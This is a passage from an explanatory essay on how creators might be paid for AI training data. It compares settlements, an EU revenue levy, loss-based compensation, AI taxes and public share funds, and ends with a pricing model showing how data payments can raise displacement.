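US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 a work for infringement, with the highest awards reserved for wilful copying. For half a million books, that is $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. The company takes in that much in about eight days at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement is best read as the price of avoiding a trial that could have bankrupted the company. It gives developers a strong reason to buy their next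 books but little reason to pay authors for training.

### A levy on model revenue

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, proposes a payment scheme that wouldn't depend on which copies were legal. Any company that sells access to an AI model in the European Union would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund if the model had been trained on publicly available content. This would apply wherever the company was based and wherever it had trained the model. In exchange, creators would lose their current right under EU law to opt out of commercial training.

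Most of the fund would go to creators and other copyright owners through collecting societies, which already collect fees when radio stations play songs. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Researchers would pay nothing. Developers who release open-source models would also pay nothing until somebody sold access to those models.

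Open Future hasn't set the percentages, so these numbers are only illustrative. If developers earned €20 billion a year from model access in the EU and paid 2%, the fund would have €400 million. If 60% of the fund went to the societies, and they had to pass half of that to authors and performers, two million registered people would get €60 each.

The 2% in this example isn't based on how much the data contributed, so no ablation or attribution score could show that it should be 1% or 10% instead. Part of a levy's appeal is that people don't have to agree on that contribution. But a developer who trained only on openly licensed text would apparently owe the same percentage as one who took everything. Creators who wanted to refuse would be worse off than they are now, because they could keep their work out only by putting it behind a paywall or some other barrier. Goetze's complaint about consent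 would remain.

The paywall exception could also shrink the open web. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe the web's old bargain, in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms sent back readers and acknowledgement. They say this bargain has broken down and owners are already more likely to withhold their most valuable material. A newspaper that expected €60 from the fund and €6 million from a licence would have a strong reason to put its archive behind a paywall.

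The engineer would probably get no money directly, because forum users have no collecting society. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* objects more generally that copyright-based payment leaves out government data, publicly funded research and decades of everyday writing. It argues for collecting money when companies deploy models and then redistributing it. Open Future's scheme would also collect money at that point, and the share for open knowledge projects would support some of what volunteers made. That share would help keep an encyclopaedia running but wouldn't pay the people who wrote it.

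Open Future consulted the developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had itself called for a levy earlier in the year. Smaller companies have good commercial reasons to like a levy, since they can't afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers and a percentage of revenue costs little while revenue is low.

### When the owner isn't the author

An illustrator who sold all rights to a picture for €300 in 2012 has no copyright left to license. If an AI company now pays to license the picture, the money goes to whoever bought the rights in 2012. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a paper by the law professor Elena Izyumenko that starts from such cases.

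Izyumenko criticizes the argument, which the European Parliament endorsed in March 2026, that developers violate creators' human rights when they don't pay copyright owners. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects people's interests in works "of which [she or] he is the author". A record label isn't the author of a song, so paying the label can satisfy copyright law without benefiting the songwriter, whose human right supposedly justified the payment.

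This is a good objection to the rhetoric, but it doesn't show that publishers should get nothing. The illustrator did receive €300, and the buyer might have paid less without being able to resell the picture.

Izyumenko considers two remedies, a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment that creators keep even after selling their copyright, and finds a weakness in each. An obvious problem with a levy is that a culture fund can give grants to people whose work no model used. The payment right would have to reach millions of creators, and if the average claim is €2 and finding each claimant costs €5, the system spends more on finding people than it pays them. Open Future borrows from both remedies. It proposes a claim that creators can't sign away and reserves a share for authors, but it leaves open the size of that share, among other questions.

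### Paying only for losses

The economist Joshua Gans would pay people for harm and ignore contribution altogether. Developers could train on anything. In an article published by the Rotman School of Management, Gans defines the loss that creators could then claim as "their profits had the AI not existed, less their current profits". The rule is:

payment = (profit without the AI) − (actual profit), if this reaches the threshold, and otherwise nothing

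Suppose the threshold is $10,000, and an illustrator who would have earned $60,000 earns $45,000. The developer pays the whole $15,000 loss. If the illustrator had earned $51,000, the loss would be $9,000 and the developer would pay nothing. The fixed damages that made piracy so expensive for Anthropic would no longer apply to training copies.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes an economic case for compensating creators after training. Gans assumes that a training set contains too many works for owners and developers to negotiate. Full copyright would then block useful training, while no copyright would leave creators unprotected. Compensation after training can do better than either policy on average, because creators who expect to be compensated for serious losses have as much reason to keep working as before.

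In *Involuntary Credit*, a response to Gans's October essay on the plan, Brinsa (2026) accepts much of this but argues that creators would have to pay to prove their losses. In the published model, everyone learns each creator's loss once the AI is on the market. A real illustrator would have to hire an expert to estimate what would have happened without AI. If the estimate costs $20,000, a $15,000 loss isn't worth claiming. Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

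A threshold also lets large total losses go uncompensated. If a million creators each lose $500 and the threshold is higher than that, the developer owes nothing for half a billion dollars in losses.

Suppose two illustrators with the same style each lose $15,000 to an image generator, but only one of them had pictures in the training set. If only people whose work the developer used can claim, that illustrator collects $15,000 and the other gets nothing, even though removing the first one's pictures would have made no visible difference to the generator. The formula measures losses against a world without the AI, which is a much bigger change than removing one illustrator's pictures from the training set. Gans's plan works better as insurance against a new technology than as payment for use, though insurance would be fairer if it covered both illustrators.

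Brinsa also worries that creators might lose their present claim and never get the compensation meant to replace it. Gans has filed a brief supporting fair use for training in the lawsuits against OpenAI. A court could accept that half of the plan, but the compensation would need a new law from Congress.

Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*, instead call for a learnright, the exclusive right to license AI training that they proposed with Andrew Ting in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*. They expect the market to arrive at a fair share of revenue, while Gans assumes that bargaining on this scale is impossible. Existing licence deals suggest that Malone and Pasquale are right about News Corp, which can negotiate, and that Gans is right about the engineer, who can't.

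### Taxes and public shares

A tax can raise money without identifying any contributor. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm by putting a price on it, to spread uneven gains and costs, and to pay for regulators. They use creative work as an example, since the people behind the training data often neither agreed to its use nor received anything. They think the disagreement over fair use may not end soon, which makes it hard to pass laws that depend on settling it. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate.

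The amount a tax raises also depends on whether it applies to revenue or profit. In the third quarter of 2026, a 2% tax on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $340 million, and a tax on its operating profit would have raised nothing. But a company has to pay a revenue tax even while losing money, and may pass it on to customers.

Shares avoid part of this problem, because a company can be valuable while losing money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 5% is $50 billion, or 33 times the book settlement. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company reached $1.5 trillion, the stake could rise to 7%, or $105 billion.

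Anthropic's reasons are its mission as a public benefit corporation and the chance that AI will disrupt many people's work. It mentions large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses. These are reasons to help people whom AI harms, or people in need. They would apply equally to a model trained only on licensed text, and they would give a writer whose job is safe no special claim on the fund.

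The fund is also less public than its name suggests. Anthropic would own it outright, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company hasn't said who will oversee it or who will benefit. Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) notes that the pledge came before a record-breaking share sale and amid growing public hostility to AI. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains that the company's larger claim, that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, also counts the founders' promise to donate 80% of their holdings and a programme that matches employees' donations. Those are private gifts, and the donors generally choose the causes.

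Under the proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI, the public would instead own the shares, and elected officials would decide how to use the income. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would do this on a larger scale. According to Faivre and Cen, it would start a public investment fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. If the fund held $5 billion of a company's shares and the company's value grew tenfold, those shares would be worth $50 billion, so a one-time tax could provide money for decades.

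Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund in a 2021 essay, and Faivre and Cen report that a recent OpenAI policy paper revived the idea. In the original version, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and every adult citizen would receive a payment. Altman proposed the fund because he expected AI to shift economic power from labour to the owners of capital. As with Anthropic's fund, the argument is based on AI's effect on people's incomes and does not depend on whether their writing was used as training data.

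A fund for US citizens could make up for wages lost in the United States, but it doesn't fit the claim that knowledge is humanity's common inheritance. A tax on a company's stock also doesn't depend on how the company got its data, so two developers of equal value would pay the same even if one had licensed every page and the other had scraped everything.

The table applies four of these schemes to the same people. The last row assumes a national fund that pays every citizen equally.

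| Scheme | Retired engineer | Illustrator who lost commissions | Large publisher | Citizen who never published anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's book settlement | Nothing | Nothing, apart from any qualifying book | About $3,000 a qualifying book, often shared with the author | Nothing |
| Open Future's levy | Probably nothing directly | A share, through a collecting society | A share, plus licence fees for anything behind a paywall | Better libraries and archives |
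| Gans's plan | Nothing, having lost no profit | Lost profit, if it is provable and above the threshold | The same, with more money to prove it | Nothing |
| Equal payments from a public fund | An equal payment | An equal payment | Nothing | An equal payment |

The engineer is an ordinary contributor to the training data, and gets money only from the scheme that pays everyone.

### How paying creators can cost them customers

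Payments also change how companies behave. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from its own AI, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The site needs the creators' pictures to train the AI, and it loses a creator's data if that creator leaves.

Suppose 1,000 buyers each want one picture, and the site has two photographers. The stronger photographer's pictures are worth $70 to a buyer whose taste they match exactly, and the weaker one's are worth $40. A picture is worth less to buyers with other tastes, by up to $100. The AI, trained on both photographers' work, makes pictures worth $55, the average of the two, but it can match any buyer's taste. Each photographer gets 30% of the revenue from their own sales. Staying on the site costs the weaker photographer $516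 and the stronger one $902, in expenses such as maintaining their collections.

When the site pays nothing for data, it has to keep the price of photographers' pictures low so that the weaker photographer sells enough to cover that $516. If a law makes the site share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the photographers, the weaker one will stay even if they sell nothing. The site can then raise the price of photographers' pictures and steer buyers to the AI. The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to one of their illustrative cases, converted into dollars.

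| | Before the AI | AI, no pay for data | AI, pay for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none on sale | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
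| Site's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Buyers' gain | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the last column than in the one before. Paying for data eliminates the weaker photographer's sales and most of the stronger one's, yet both earn far more than they did without it. Buyers lose almost everything they gained, because an AI picture is worth only $55 to them and photographers' pictures now cost $62.50. The total gain to everyone rises by about 5% because more buyers get a picture that suits them.

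The site does worse here, so it wouldn't pay for data unless a law required it. It might pay voluntarily if the photographers' costs were higher, because keeping the weaker photographer through sales alone would then mean lower prices and more lost AI revenue.

The gap widens as the AI improves. Without payment for data, the site charges more for AI pictures but doesn't change the photographers' prices or sales. With payment, it keeps steering buyers towards the AI, and once AI pictures are worth $70, the photographers sell nothing, though their income from data continues to grow.

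Photographers who mainly need an income should welcome the law, but those who want an audience, or the reputation that brings in private commissions, could reasonably prefer 49 customers and no profit to $7,116 and no customers. The model leaves out reputation. It also assumes the pictures already exist, so it can't show whether a photographer without customers would keep producing good ones.

The result depends on photographers being able to take their data with them when they leave. Luo and colleagues have in mind a licence that expires or a supply of new pictures that stops. Developers who scrape the web have no such reason to protect anyone's sales, so writers have no protection of this kind to lose by being paid.

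The assumption of only two photographers also matters a great deal. Each supplies half of the training data, so the site has to keep both. On a real picture site with a million contributors, one person's departure would barely affect the AI, so the site wouldn't hold down its prices to keep them. The argument is more convincing for a group that could leave together, such as the members of a large agency.

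Luo and colleagues also varied how the site shares the money. With equal shares, the weaker photographer stays even if the AI learns almost nothing from their pictures, as long as the stronger photographer's pictures are at least about 1.4 times as good. When the site pays according to how much each photographer's pictures improve the AI, the stronger photographer gets more of the money, and the weaker one's payment may no longer cover the cost of staying if their pictures contribute very little. So a law that tied payments more closely to contribution could leave a displaced photographer without customers or income from data.
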